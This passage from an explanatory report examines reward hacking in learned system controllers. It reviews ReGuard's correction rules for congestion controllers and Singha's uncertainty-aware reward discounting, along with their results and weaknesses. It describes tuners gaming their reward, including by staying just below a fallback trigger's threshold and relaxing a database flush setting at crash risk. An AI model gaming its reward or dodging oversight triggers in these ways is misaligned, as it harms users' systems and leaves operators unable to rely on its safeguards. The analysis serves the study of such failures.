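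In simulation and emulation, the first set of rules removed 79 to 85 per cent of the shortfall under the worst conditions that ReGuard had found. Hè and colleagues then searched again for failures of the protected controllers and added the new cases. After three rounds, Sage's average shortfall was 3.8 per cent. The rules also reduced the small shortfall on normal traffic by 19 to 36 per cent. Retraining did much worse, in one case making Sage's normal shortfall about 15 times as large. The main drawback of the rules was the extra computing time. With them, Sage's decisions took about half of the 10 milliseconds available, up from 41 per cent.

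These results are encouraging for failures that lower the reward. But a trigger that uses only the measurements in the reward will miss any harm the reward misses. For example, a fallback that takes over when the web service's latency passes 200 milliseconds would not act at six servers, where latency is 185 milliseconds. A trigger set at 1 per cent of requests dropped would already act at eight servers.

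ReGuard's corrections could make reward hacking worse because they push the controller towards decisions that earned more reward. If that reward doesn't account for other senders, a rule that makes a cautious sender more aggressive could raise that sender's score by taking bandwidth from the others. This is an inference from the design, since the tests did not measure fairness.

If the tuner keeps learning, engineers must also decide how to score the periods when the fallback is in control. If they discard those periods from the training data, the tuner receives no penalty for causing a takeover, much as Composer received none for broken tool calls. If they penalise takeovers, the tuner may learn to stay just below the trigger's threshold, which is enough only if the trigger measures the harm and the threshold is safe.

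### Discounting rewards that look uncertain

Another approach tries to make the learner cautious about rewards that may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimators of each action's value and also collects several human ratings of it. The learner then chooses the action with the highest adjusted score,

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

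where μ is the average estimated value, σₘ is the disagreement among the estimators and σₕ is the disagreement among the raters. In the tests, λ was 2 and both α and β were 0.5.

Suppose one action has an estimated value of 10, with disagreements of 1 among the estimators and 2 among the raters. Its adjusted score is 10/(1 + 1 + 2), or 2.5. A second action has an estimated value of 6 and disagreements of 0.2 and 0.1. Its adjusted score is 6/(1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about 4.6, so the learner picks the second action.

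Singha tested the method in small grid worlds where some squares gave a reward of 4 but harmed the true goal. In the largest grid, a learner using the method visited these traps 274 times in the last 100 runs, compared with about 4,290 for a standard learner, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. Three other methods, which respectively limit policy updates, enforce constraints and penalise unfamiliar actions, did no better than the standard learner.

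It is less clear how well the learner did its task. In the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for a standard learner. An agent that wandered for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap would also get −4.0, from step penalties. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but the returns in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

The tests also made the traps easier to detect than they might be in practice. One of the simulated raters was designed to give much noisier ratings at traps than elsewhere, so disagreement between raters pointed to the traps. Without using that disagreement, the learner visited traps four times in the smallest grid, compared with about 16 times for the standard learner and close to zero for the full method. The version without disagreement is closer to what an operator could use on a database or cooling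 plant, where nobody rates individual actions.

The formula works as intended only when values are positive, so it would need changing for many tuners. Dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero. If the two actions above had values of −10 and −6, their adjusted scores would be −2.5 and −4.6, and the learner would pick the worse and less certain one. BCOOLER's reward, the negative of energy use, is always below zero. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty would avoid this problem.

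Singha did not try the method on a real system. The other tests used two simulated walking robots, and training took two to three times as much computation as it did with a single estimator.

The method also assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where the estimators or raters disagree. That may hold for a rarely tried action, but a tuner that repeats a hack collects plenty of consistent data about it. For example, relaxing a database's flush setting raises throughput in trial after trial, so the estimators would come to agree that it is a good choice. Their agreement would reflect the higher throughput but not the risk of losing transactions in a crash.
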